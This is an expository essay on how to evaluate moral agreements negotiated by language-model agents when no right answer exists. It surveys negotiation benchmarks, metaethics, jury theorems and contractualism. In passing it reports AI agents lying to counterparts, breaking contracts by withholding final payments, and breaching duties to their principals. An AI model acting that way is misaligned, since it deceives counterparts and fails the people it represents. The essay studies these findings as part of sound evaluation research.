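# Evaluating Ethical Agreements Negotiated by AI Agents When There Is No Agreed Right Answer

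## What does it mean to judge a moral agreement without a right answer?

In a negotiation, parties with different aims exchange proposals until they settle on terms or walk away. Language models can now do this for people. An *agent* here is a language model whose instructions give it a goal, a value or someone to represent. Its *principal* is the person or group it negotiates for. The agents write to each other in ordinary language, make offers, accept or refuse them, and stop when they have a deal or run out of turns.

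Many trials of such agents have concerned money. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. It gave each a $100 budget and a Claude agent, then let the agents haggle for a week in the office's messaging system. Nobody could step in or approve a deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and that one agent bought its employee a snowboard identical to one the employee already had.

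Agency law has long governed people who act on behalf of others. An agent owes its principal loyalty, obedience to the limits of its authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, turned these duties into checks on a transcript and tested 17 models in consumer disputes over matters such as refunds and deposits. The models breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached, so reaching an agreement does not show that an agent has served its principal well.

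Moral questions make it harder to say who the principal is. In many experiments, the designers give an agent an *assigned value* to represent, such as keeping confidences, rather than a person, so nobody can complain about the result. Outside the laboratory, an agent may well represent several real people. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes deployments in which AI systems represent many parties whose outlooks are sometimes irreconcilable.

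### Scores, fallbacks and efficient deals

A *utility score* is a number that represents how much a party values a deal overall. A job candidate might give 8 points to a well-paid job in a distant city and 6 to a lower-paid one near home. In a scored game, the designers set these scores in advance for every possible deal and show each agent only its own scores.

A party's *fallback* is what it gets if there is no agreement. If a bike seller already has a firm offer of $40 from a neighbour, the seller's fallback is $40, and the seller would do better to walk away than to accept $38. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on business-school exercises, defines a party's surplus as its score for the deal minus its fallback. If the bike sells for $65, the seller's surplus is $25.

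A deal is *Pareto-efficient* when no other available deal is better for one party and worse for none. Suppose the candidate and the employer agree on a start in March, although the candidate would prefer April and the employer does not mind either way. Moving the start to April would help the candidate without hurting the employer, so the March deal is inefficient. But efficiency does not determine how the parties should divide the gains from a deal. When two people haggle only over a price, every price at which they might trade is efficient, because each dollar one of them gains is a dollar the other loses.

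When scores are fixed in advance, an evaluator can measure how well each agent negotiated. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, compares each agent's play with what bargaining theory predicts given its payoffs. This distinguishes agents that create value from those that give it to the other side or destroy it through delay. Prices can also reveal losses that the losing side doesn't notice. In one run of Anthropic's market, a stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while in another run with the same buyer and seller, the company's smallest model got $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides, so the survey alone would not have shown who had done worse.

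### Bargaining over values

A moral dispute has no equivalent of a price. Spang (2023), in *Compromise in Political Theory*, distinguishes compromises over interests, such as the price of a pound of apples, from compromises over principles, such as abortion rights. Spang grants that the line is fuzzy, since people can present a budget as either, and suggests a spectrum. Towards the moral end, whoever gives way on a principle helps to bring about something they still believe is wrong. This is also why Spang separates compromise from consensus, in which the parties change their minds. Parties to a compromise *agree to* terms without *agreeing with* them.

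Research on human negotiators partly supports this. The Program on Negotiation's *Value Conflict* describes a 2007 study in which Jeremy Ginges and colleagues presented peace proposals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students who supported Hamas. All three groups rejected deals that required a concession on a core issue, and adding substantial economic aid repelled them. *Reframing Sacred Values* reports the same reaction: people take the money as an insult, and agreement becomes harder to reach. This is a problem for payoff tables, where adding money to a deal is supposed to raise its score. All three groups were more receptive when the other side made a painful concession on one of its own sacred values, such as an official apology.

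People do sometimes trade values. Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, had 127 pairs negotiate and found that joint outcomes were generally lower in value conflicts than in resource conflicts, but this pattern reversed after an exercise in affirming the other negotiator. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked people which resolution of a dilemma was morally right. Many chose a compromise that partly satisfied both values, which they regarded as the right answer rather than a second best.

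A moral compromise often affects someone who had no part in making it, unlike the sale of a bike, which mostly concerns two people. Spang's review discusses the political theorist Ford's argument that we should therefore think of compromise as having three poles, the third being whoever has to live with the result.

### The therapist's dilemma

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) includes a case with all these features. The paper describes training a language model to settle value conflicts with a copy of itself. In this case, a therapist's client confesses to committing a serious crime years ago, for which another person is now in prison. Reporting the confession would breach confidentiality and destroy the therapist's career, but staying silent would leave an innocent person in prison. Agent A is assigned the value of honouring confidentiality, and agent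 B is assigned the value of pursuing justice for the prisoner.

Suppose that they have four options and score them as follows. These are invented scores, for illustration only.

| Option | Agent A (confidentiality) | Agent B (justice) |
|---|---|---|
| S: stay silent | 10 | 0 |
| V: press the client to disclose voluntarily | 7 | 5 |
| N: notify the authorities through a lawyer without naming the client | 4 | 7 |
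| R: report the client | 0 | 10 |
| Fallback: no agreement | 3 | 3 |

The original dilemma has no numbers, and someone else could reasonably assign different ones. V keeps the client's secret but turns therapy into pressure, so A marks it down a little. B marks it down more because the client may refuse. N informs the authorities, which B favors, though an anonymous tip may contain too little detail to free anyone. For A, the drawback of N is that it reveals most of what the client said in confidence.

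If failure to agree meant that nobody spoke up, A could get the 10 points for silence by refusing every offer and would have no reason to bargain. A fallback of 3 points for each agent makes sense only if deadlock leads to a different outcome, such as a ruling by a professional ethics committee that neither agent can predict. On that assumption, V and N are the only options that leave both agents better off than deadlock.

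Anantaprayoon and colleagues' trained model settled on V. Their untrained model proposed something nearer to N, an anonymous disclosure by the client that a legal intermediary would verify. In the published dialogue, agent A, which represented confidentiality, opened by suggesting anonymous reporting, and agent B, which represented the prisoner, replied with voluntary disclosure. This is odd because, on the invented scores, each agent proposed the middle option that suits the other better. The final text includes the claim that the plan "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", but it has no provision for a client who refuses.

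### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

No one can look up whether V is the right resolution. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, distinguish moral temptations, where one of the options is wrong, from ethical dilemmas, where two right options conflict. For temptations, researchers collect verdicts from people and mark a model against them. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, object to doing the same with dilemmas, which "have no right answer, by design". Marking against a ground truth, meaning an independently established right answer, assumes that moral facts exist and that we have access to them. "No ground truth" can therefore mean either that there are no moral facts or that they exist but we have no access to them.

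An answer may exist that nobody can verify. For example, the therapist has only the client's word that the client committed the crime. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, can likewise hold that "the therapist ought to report" is true or false even if we can't find out which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Anti-Realism* notes a tension in this view, because all of us might be wrong about a fact that does not depend on our opinions. An evaluator in this position needs more evidence and can look for it from experts, better arguments, or judges who reached the same view separately. Agreement between A and B would be some evidence if they had reasoned independently, but in Anantaprayoon and colleagues' experiment they were two copies of one model.

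A different problem arises when no authority can settle a reasonable disagreement. The Niskanen Center's *The Why and How of Reasonable Disagreement* defines reasonable disagreement as the kind that would persist even among people who are informed, reflective and sincere, so more evidence will not end it. A licensing board can tell the therapist what the profession permits, but A and B can still disagree about whether the profession is right. Philosophers of public reason ask instead whether a rule is justifiable to everyone who must live under it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Reason*, a rule can meet this standard without being correct, but the standard does not reduce to what people already accept. An evaluator who marks V as "right" in such a dispute is taking a side in it.

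Finally, there may be no moral fact to find. Noncognitivists think that a moral judgement expresses an attitude and does not aim at truth. Error theorists think that it aims at truth but is always false, much as an atheist thinks of statements about God. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think that these depend on us, just as a diamond is worth $1,000 only because we value it that much. According to Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, 62% of the nearly 2,000 philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. An evaluator can therefore hardly take either view for granted.

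LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that benchmarking ethics is impossible if moral realism is false. That seems right under noncognitivism and error theory, since there would be no correct answers to record. But it doesn't seem to follow under non-objectivism, which holds that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. The price of a diamond depends on people's attitudes too, yet we can know it, and we might also be able to know the attitudes that moral facts depend on.

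The difference affects how to interpret a result. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of people favour V. If there is a hidden right answer, the figure is weak evidence of what it is. If the disagreement is reasonable, the figure shows how popular V is but gives no grounds for telling the other 30% that they are mistaken. If morality depends on a community's attitudes, the figure might come close to being the answer.

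Published evaluations do not always make clear which reading they intend. A common method is to give people and models the same questionnaire and compare the distributions of their answers, which *Position* (2026), a critique of moral benchmarks, calls relatively straightforward. Interpreting the results is harder. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, complains that researchers often present sociological facts about opinion as facts of ethics. Evaluators can avoid that mistake without settling metaethics if they state what their score measures.

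### What an evaluator may want to know

Someone with no view on what the therapist should do can still ask five main questions about a deal between A and B.

Deciding whether the agents agreed at all requires a definition of agreement. Anantaprayoon and colleagues had another language model decide, and told it to count only a concrete plan that both agents supported, not vague principles, postponement or an agent reluctantly giving in. They also warn that fast agreement may be a sign of premature compromise.

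An evaluator can judge a deal by the parties' own values. For V, this means asking how well it protects confidentiality by A's standards and how much it helps the prisoner by B's. The evaluator does not have to rank the two values, but someone has to score V on each.

One test of an agreement is whether it is fair to everyone it affects. A split that treats A and B evenly may still be hard on the client or the prisoner, neither of whom took part in the negotiation.

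One way to judge an agreement is to ask whether the principals would accept it. If B speaks for a real prisoner, that person may object to a plan under which their release depends on the real culprit's conscience.

We can judge a moral agreement partly by whether the agents reached it for acceptable reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that people and models often reach the same moral verdict on different grounds. The models more often cited harm, safety and justice, while the people more often cited promises, trust and the particulars of the situation. Two negotiating agents can also agree for different reasons. A and B might settle on V because a voluntary confession serves both values, or because one of them gave in to whatever the other had written last, and the wording of the agreement could be identical in both cases.

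## What do negotiation benchmarks for AI agents measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so researchers can compare models. In scored games, evaluators mark results against points that the designers fix in advance. Value-conflict tasks give the agents a moral or legal question without such points, so their designers have to find something else to measure.

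### Games with a private score sheet

Lawrence Susskind described "scoreable games" in 1985 as a way to teach people to negotiate, and Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues turned the format into a benchmark for language models in 2024. In their standard game, six parties negotiate five issues in a construction project, such as how many storeys a tower should have, and 720 deals are possible. Each party has a private score sheet that gives a deal at most 100 points, and a minimum score below which it should refuse. A lead party makes the opening proposal, the parties then make proposals in random order for 24 rounds, and the lead party proposes the final deal. The deal passes if at least five of the six parties get their minimum, including the two that hold a veto. Abdelnabi and colleagues set the scores and minimums by hand. Of the 720 deals, 55 pass and only 12 give all six parties their minimum.

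Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran the benchmark on more models. One of its measures is how often agents leak their private scores, but most of the leaks in the new runs came from faults in the code. Each model had to put its public message between markers, and when it left them out, the program showed its private notes to the other parties. The program also had two other faults that can make a model look better than it is. It lowered the lead party's minimum by 10 points in every game, and it used an earlier proposal whenever it could not read the final one.

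Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added three welfare scores (the sum of the parties' points, the lowest party's points and the product of all six) to check whether five parties were doing well at the expense of the sixth. They found no sign of this, since the three scores mostly rose and fell together. They also wrote a simple program that goes through the issues in random order and improves its own score until it reaches its minimum. In one game, 79% of the program's runs ended in a passing deal and 70% in a deal that satisfied all six parties, compared with 65% and 10% for GPT-4 in the original study. Evidently, a negotiator can do well in this game without understanding the subject being negotiated.

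### Splitting the surplus

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu et al., 2026) presents AgenticPay, which has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, and others have several of each. In an apartment rental, the agents might negotiate the rent, the length of the lease and who pays for utilities. Each agent has private weights that give every term a value in money, so the evaluator can calculate the largest possible total gain and express each side's gain as a fraction of it. The price only moves money from one side to the other, so only the other terms can increase the total.

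The main score gives a deal 20 points for existing and up to 80 more for its quality, and takes off about 1% for each round after the first. Quality is four times the product of the two sides' shares of the surplus. If the agents capture the whole surplus in the first round and split it evenly, they score 100. If one side takes the whole surplus, the product is zero and the deal scores 20. A deal that wastes half of the surplus but splits the rest evenly scores 40. Ranking deals only by total gains would reverse the order of those last two, so the scoring formula already includes a judgment about fairness.

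The agents nearly always reached a deal, with only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations running out of time, depending on the model. Yet the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged just 42.3 points. Liu and colleagues also report how often deals came close to the Pareto frontier, the set of efficient deals, and how often they were both efficient and reasonably even. They still count a split of about 72 to 28 as reasonably even. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier in 21.2% of its deals and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. But the two models reached deals that were both efficient and reasonably even at almost the same rate, 8.5% and 8.1%, because many of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided.

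Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* that negotiation, unlike mathematics or computer code, has no built-in check on whether an answer is right. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, creates one by having the agent haggle over a single price with a program that plays the buyer or seller. The evaluator knows the program's price limit, urgency and temperament, but the agent has to guess them. A language model puts the program's moves into words but doesn't influence them. In a third of the episodes, no price suits both sides, so the agent should walk away.

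In the other episodes, the main score is the share of the available surplus that the agent keeps, which equals its agreement rate multiplied by the average share it keeps when it agrees. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed in 99.9% of these episodes and kept 52% of the surplus when it agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in 99.3% but kept 70%. GPT-4o-mini agreed in only 52% and kept 36%, so its score was 0.52 × 0.36, or about 0.19. It did worse than a script that closed 30% of the remaining distance to its price limit with each offer.

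This score counts only one side's result, so an agent that left its opponent nothing would get full marks. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) use similar scoring in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They ran 15,000 price negotiations among five models and scored each model on whether it kept to its price limit, how much of the surplus it took and how often it closed a deal. (This appears to be the analysis that Yale promoted in December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).) The best model opened with extreme offers, then conceded enough to close, and had the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. The model that conceded most readily did worst on both measures as a buyer. Readiness to concede is a fault under this scoring, but it may not be one in a negotiation over a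 client's confession.

PieArena measures creating value and taking it separately. Zhu and colleagues add up both parties' surpluses to get the "total pie" and calculate each party's share. They pair a model with a copy of itself to see how large a pie it can make. In a job-offer exercise, pairs of business students reached 87% of the largest possible pie on average, pairs of GPT-5 reached 96%, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80%. They pair different models, or a model and a student, to see who takes more. GPT-5 took 60% of the pie when it haggled with students over the price of a property. In a hiring negotiation with several issues, it took 46%, which was not reliably different from half.

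PieArena also uses judge models to estimate how often each agent lied and how its opponent would regard it afterwards, which shares of the pie alone don't show. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share, and agents with better reputations than their opponents tended to get a smaller one. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. For example, o4-mini-high's lie rate was 6% in negotiations with several issues and 47% when only price was negotiated.

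All these scores assume that an agent bargains for the preferences on its score sheet. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. They had a model negotiate car sales with itself over ten terms, giving the buyer and the seller random weights for each. They measured how far each deal was from the nearest efficient contract and from the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the largest product of gains. The final terms depended much more on the first price proposed than on the weights. Telling the seller what the buyer cared about made the buyer better off and the seller worse off, because the seller tended to accommodate the buyer without asking for anything in return. If agents with assigned moral values behave the same way, their agreements may depend more on who made the first proposal than on those values.

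### Contracts in ordinary language

A moral agreement is normally a piece of text, and someone has to turn it into numbers before a payoff table is useful. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) does this for supply contracts with a simulation called ContractSim. In its main setting, one agent wants regular deliveries of meals and the other has to make them from ingredients that may spoil or change in price. The agents can write any clauses they like, as long as they state the core terms. Another language model then translates the contract into prices, quantities, payment dates and a few kinds of contingency clause, such as permission to substitute one dish for another. The simulation uses this translation to calculate how much each side would gain on average from carrying out the contract. A manual check of the translations found no errors.

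Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract, and 84.9% of the contracts left both sides better off than they would have been without a deal. The results were much worse when prices and losses were hard to predict. In one such environment, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides.

These figures assume that each side keeps its word as long as the other does. In a separate test, Sajja and Zimmermann gave models ready-made contracts to carry out. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol was the first to break the contract in 90% of its games against a supplier that kept its word, typically by withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived. The prompts told the models only to maximise their own gains, and breaches were much rarer when the prompts prohibited them. The score for option V in the therapist's dilemma, voluntary disclosure, also assumes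 that the client goes through with it, which the client may not do.

### Which model is best?

Even with a fixed payoff table, which model does better depends on the game, the prompt and the metric. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that in one of the six-party games, Mistral-Small reached passing deals in 40% of runs and Qwen2.5-72B in 30%. In another game, Mistral-Small reached no passing deals, while Qwen2.5-72B reached them in 80% of runs. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so chance could easily explain the first difference, but not the second. In AgenticPay, one open-weight model was slightly ahead of another with a single buyer and seller, but fell behind it in larger markets.

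It is hard to say what makes one game harder than another for a given model. The five original six-party games differ little in how much the parties' preferences overlap, and all five concern construction projects. Abdelnabi and colleagues also supplied a prompt for generating new games, but all ten games the replication team generated with it were about construction projects too.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested 16 versions of the prompt with different combinations of four aids, such as instructions to plan ahead or to consider the other parties' preferences. GPT-4o mini's rate of passing deals ranged from 5% to 65% and was highest with no aids. Such changes can also change how models rank. When Zhu and colleagues gave their agents extra steps for tracking the opponent's interests and planning a strategy, ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th to 7th of 13 models in negotiations with several issues.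 The strongest models improved much less.

The results from the 16 prompts also depend heavily on the metric. Qwen2.5-72B beat GPT-4o mini with every prompt when a deal had to satisfy only five of the six parties. It never beat GPT-4o mini when a deal had to satisfy all six, although both models rarely managed this. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third on AgenticPay's main score but reached the Pareto frontier most often. In a construction project, it may be reasonable to override one party in six, but if that party is someone in prison for another person's crime, deciding whether a deal must satisfy five parties or all six is a moral choice.

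Scored games therefore measure how skilfully agents pursue preferences that a designer has fixed. This is useful for evaluating an agent that will buy a car, but in a moral dispute the parties may disagree about the scores themselves. On the invented scores for the therapist's dilemma, option V gives the agents a combined gain of 6 points over the fallback, and option N, notifying the authorities through a lawyer, gives them 5. Suppose another designer thinks the client will probably refuse to disclose anything, and so gives V 3 points for agent B instead of 5. V's combined gain falls to 4 points, below N's 5, and V is no better for B than deadlock. The agents' conversation could be the same in both cases. Zhu and colleagues leave negotiations with ambiguous payoffs to future work.

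### Votes, value labels and cooperation

Designers of value-conflict tasks have tried several substitutes for the payoff table, besides the judge model that Anantaprayoon and colleagues used to detect agreement. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) uses votes. It gives groups of models one of four legal dilemmas about AI regulation. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. The agent whose rule wins gets 10 points, and tied agents get 5 each. The agents have no assigned values and gain nothing from a rule's content.

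In groups of ten different models, 30 of 120 rounds ended without a winner. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds, and Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. These results depended on who was voting as well as on whose proposals the other models liked. Most models in the mixed groups voted for themselves in 15% to 33% of rounds, compared with 87% in a group of five copies of Llama 2. Agents in mixed groups returned a vote they had received in the previous round 16% of the time, compared with 45% in groups of copies.

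Even the win rate is hard to interpret. Gemma 3's win rate rose from 1% in the mixed groups to 19% among copies of itself. Hota and Jokinen take this as a sign that weaker models gain ground in uniform groups, but five copies of any model will average close to 20% whenever ties are rare, however good or bad their proposals are, because one of the copies wins every round that has a winner.

*CoopValue* (Tang and Yeh, 2026) uses value labels to measure which values a model favours when two conflict. Its 1,778 scenarios cover every possible conflict between two of the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which include security, achievement and benevolence. The cooperation in each scenario is reciprocal, altruistic or "coopetitive", where the partners are also rivals. Tang and Yeh tested 24 models and compared which values each one favoured in the different kinds of cooperation.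 They describe each model's preferences and do not claim that one value is the right one to favour.

Turning such a profile into a payoff table, with more points for the values a model prefers, works only if the preferences form a consistent order. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), a study of how models choose between values in moral dilemmas, found cycles in nearly all the models it covers, as if someone preferred security to freedom, freedom to tradition, and tradition to security. No set of points can represent preferences like these. The study attributes the cycles to models responding to cues in the particular scenario, so that "stimulation" may suggest freedom in one story and rebellion in another. Even a consistent order would not give the size of each payoff. Knowing that agent A puts confidentiality first does not determine whether an anonymous tip lowers its payoff by 3 points or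 8.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) describes MoralSim, whose designers keep the payoffs but also define cooperation as the moral choice. MoralSim sets two standard games in business stories. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. In the public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a common pool that benefits everyone. In one of the stories, two AI companies choose between training data that respects users' privacy and data that violates it, and a company that is alone in violating privacy gets 75% of the new users. The agents cannot talk to each other, so they don't negotiate in the usual sense.

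Across nine models, the average rate of cooperation in these stories ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Every model cooperated more than it did in versions of the games without a moral story, where the highest rate was 34%. Backmann and colleagues also measured how much each model earned relative to the most it could have earned, but this score adds almost nothing to the cooperation rate. Defecting always earns more within a round, so each model's two percentages add up to about 100, and the two scores rank the models in exactly opposite orders.

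The moral label is open to dispute. In the main experiments, the opponent either always cooperates or always defects. In one story, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. An agent gets full marks for continuing to share its earnings with a partner who cheats it every month, although many people would see nothing wrong with stopping. Cooperation can also harm others. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between agents, warns that agents may cooperate while disregarding everyone else, as companies do when they collude. In the therapist's dilemma, A and B would cooperate perfectly if they both agreed to stay silent.

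### What remains without the key

The table below lists each benchmark's key and what an evaluator could still measure without it.

| Benchmark | Task | Main metrics | Source of the key | Does the metric survive without the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-party scoreable games | Agree on five issues in a construction project | Deals that satisfy five or six parties; sum, minimum and product of scores | Scores and minimums chosen by hand | No, though one can still count proposals and deals |
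| AgenticPay | Buy and sell goods and services | Main score; frontier rate; fair-and-efficient rate | Formulas with private weights for each agent | No, apart from timeouts and number of rounds |
| TERMS-Bench | Haggle over a price with a program | Agreement rate; share of surplus kept | The program's price limit and behaviour | Agreement rate only |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Haggle over a price with another model | Limits kept; share of surplus; deal rate | Preset price limits | Deal rate only |
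| PieArena | Business-school exercises | Size and share of the pie; lie rate; reputation | Fixed payoffs; judge models for lies and reputation | Pie: no. Lies and reputation: largely |
| ContractSim | Write and carry out a supply contract | Mutual benefit; breaches | Simulation of the translated contract | Benefit: no. Breaches: yes, if the terms are clear |
| NomicLaw | Propose legal rules and vote | Win rate; self-votes; returned votes | The agents' own votes | Yes, as a measure of popularity |
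| CoopValue | Choose between two values when cooperating | Values favoured | Labels from Schwartz's theory | No, only the unlabelled choices remain |
| MoralSim | Cooperate or defect in a business story | Cooperation rate; relative payoff | Designers' definition of the moral choice; payoff formulas | Cooperation rate: yes, but not as a measure of morality |

PieArena's lie rate could also be used in a moral negotiation, because a judge can compare an agent's claims with its private instructions. If agent B told agent A that the prisoner had only weeks to live, and nothing in B's instructions supported this, a judge could mark the claim as a lie without deciding what the therapist should do. An evaluator can likewise identify breaches of contract by comparing what the parties did with what they promised.

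Agreement rates are the easiest measure to apply to ethical negotiations, but they are much less informative there. In TERMS-Bench, agreement is a success when some price suits both sides and a mistake when none does, and the evaluator can tell these cases apart only because the price limits are known. The therapist's dilemma has no payoff table, so an evaluator can count how often A and B agree but cannot tell from the count whether one of them should have walked away.

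## Does reaching agreement show that the agreement is a good one?

The *agreement rate* is the share of started negotiations that end in a deal. Researchers often report it alongside the *rounds to agreement*, the average number of rounds a group needed to settle. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures for a scored game in which five parties negotiate over a project and one of them secretly wants the talks to fail.

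The average number of rounds includes only successful games, which can make strict rules look efficient. Suppose five negotiations succeed in round 2 and five in round 14, for an average of 8. If the organisers stop the talks after round 10, only the five quick negotiations succeed and the average falls to 2, although nobody has negotiated faster.

Neither measure depends on what the deal contains. When Sarker and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-Mini without step-by-step reasoning, the parties reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in 67.8% of those deals a party accepted less than its fallback. With reasoning, the agreement rate fell to 95.5%, and the share of deals in which a party accepted less than its fallback fell to 14.7%. Without the private score sheets, the model would have appeared to negotiate better when it did not reason.

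In a value-conflict task, an evaluator needs some other reason to think that agreement is worth anything. Philosophers have suggested that an agreement might be evidence that its terms are right, might make them right, or might be worth having regardless of who is right. But it might also be worse than no agreement.

### Agreement as evidence

If several people consider a question separately and reach the same answer, that is some reason to believe it. The French mathematician Condorcet made this idea precise in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

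Suppose three ethicists who have never met must choose between two options in the therapist's dilemma: option V, pressing the client to disclose voluntarily, and option N, notifying the authorities through a lawyer. Suppose also that one option is right and each ethicist has a 70% chance of picking it. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine ethicists, the figure is about 90%. But if each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more ethicists lowers that figure.

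Unanimity is stronger evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that if each of K independent advisers is right with probability p, a unanimous panel is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K). This comes to 92.7% for the three ethicists and 84.5% for two of them. The formula matters because the votes alone don't show whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

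Critics often object that moral questions have no correct answer for a vote to find, but the theorem does not require moral realism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). A standard that a society has constructed for itself would be enough, provided that it existed before the vote and does not depend on how the group deliberates or counts votes. The theorem therefore does not apply if V is right because the agents chose it, since there would be no prior correct answer for their votes to track.

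Independence is harder to defend, because people who never speak to each other may still have read the same textbooks or heard the same lying witness. One could try to restore independence by considering only cases in which these shared influences are the same. But when the shared evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Its solution is a weaker theorem, which assumes that voters are competent more often than not and gives up the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

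Negotiators also talk before they agree, which gives them common sources and makes their views less independent. But talking may also make each of them better informed. In one of the encyclopedia's illustrations, discussion raises a voter's chance of being right from 40% to 80%, which would easily be worth some loss of independence. But discussion can also spread a mistake to the whole group.

Agents with assigned values also argue for those values rather than trying to find the right answer. Agent A argues for confidentiality because it was instructed to. In some jury theorems, voters who pursue their own interests can still arrive at what is best for the group, but these theorems rely on having many voters, and the therapist's dilemma has one agent on each side.

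### Agreement that makes an outcome right

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. In the perfect case, there is an independent standard for a just result and a procedure sure to meet it. If a cake should be divided equally, we can let one person cut it and take the last slice. In the imperfect case, there is a standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, yet even a careful trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, like the prisoner in the therapist's dilemma. In the pure case, there is no independent standard. If gamblers freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting winnings are fair.

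Condorcet's theorem assumes that a right answer exists and that a vote, like a trial, may miss it. If a moral negotiation were more like gambling, where a fair procedure makes any result fair, an evaluator would only have to check the procedure, and the lack of a ground truth would not matter.

Rawls applied the idea to the basic principles of a society. In *A Theory of Justice*, he argues that the principles the parties agree on are fair because they choose them without knowing what place they will have in that society. Agents A and B are in nearly the opposite position, since each knows which side it is on.

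The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks instead whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) sets out three limits on the objections that count. An objection must concern a person's interests, so an appeal to the dignity of the profession does not count. It must be one that anyone in the same position could make. It must also be based on how the principle affects one individual, so small burdens on many people cannot be added together.

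In the therapist's dilemma, anyone in prison for someone else's crime could object to a principle that requires therapists to stay silent. A thousand future clients who would each feel slightly less free to talk could not add their complaints together to outweigh that objection. A single client whose life depended on confidential treatment might have a comparably strong objection. These comparisons don't depend on who actually agreed, because people can refuse a principle unreasonably or accept one they had good reason to reject.

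Jürgen Habermas argues that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in open discussion. Participants must be free to speak and to question any claim, and they must be persuaded only by the better argument. He distinguishes the resulting consensus, which everyone accepts for the same reasons, from a bargained compromise, which each party may accept for its own reasons. By this standard, a deal between A and B is defective whatever its terms, because the client had no chance to take part.

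David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) starts from self-interest and treats moral rules as constraints that rational people would accept because each of them gains. Gauthier proposes that bargainers choose the deal in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. On the invented scores, only V and N leave both agents above their fallback of 3, so each agent can hope for at most 7, a gain of 4. Under V, agent B gets 5 and gives up half of its possible gain. Under N, agent A gets 4 and gives up three quarters. Gauthier's rule therefore selects V.

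Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to AI in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They describe a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents join freely because each expects to do better than it would under its best outside option. The agreement must be free of deception, manipulation and coercion.

All these views face the objection that the fair conditions, rather than the agreement, justify the outcome, and that people need moral views to decide what is fair. For example, they must decide whether the client should have a representative, and whether an innocent prisoner should have to bargain for freedom at all. Scanlon's test faces a related worry. If an objection is already a good reason against a principle, the principle seems wrong for that reason, and it is unclear what the idea of agreement adds.

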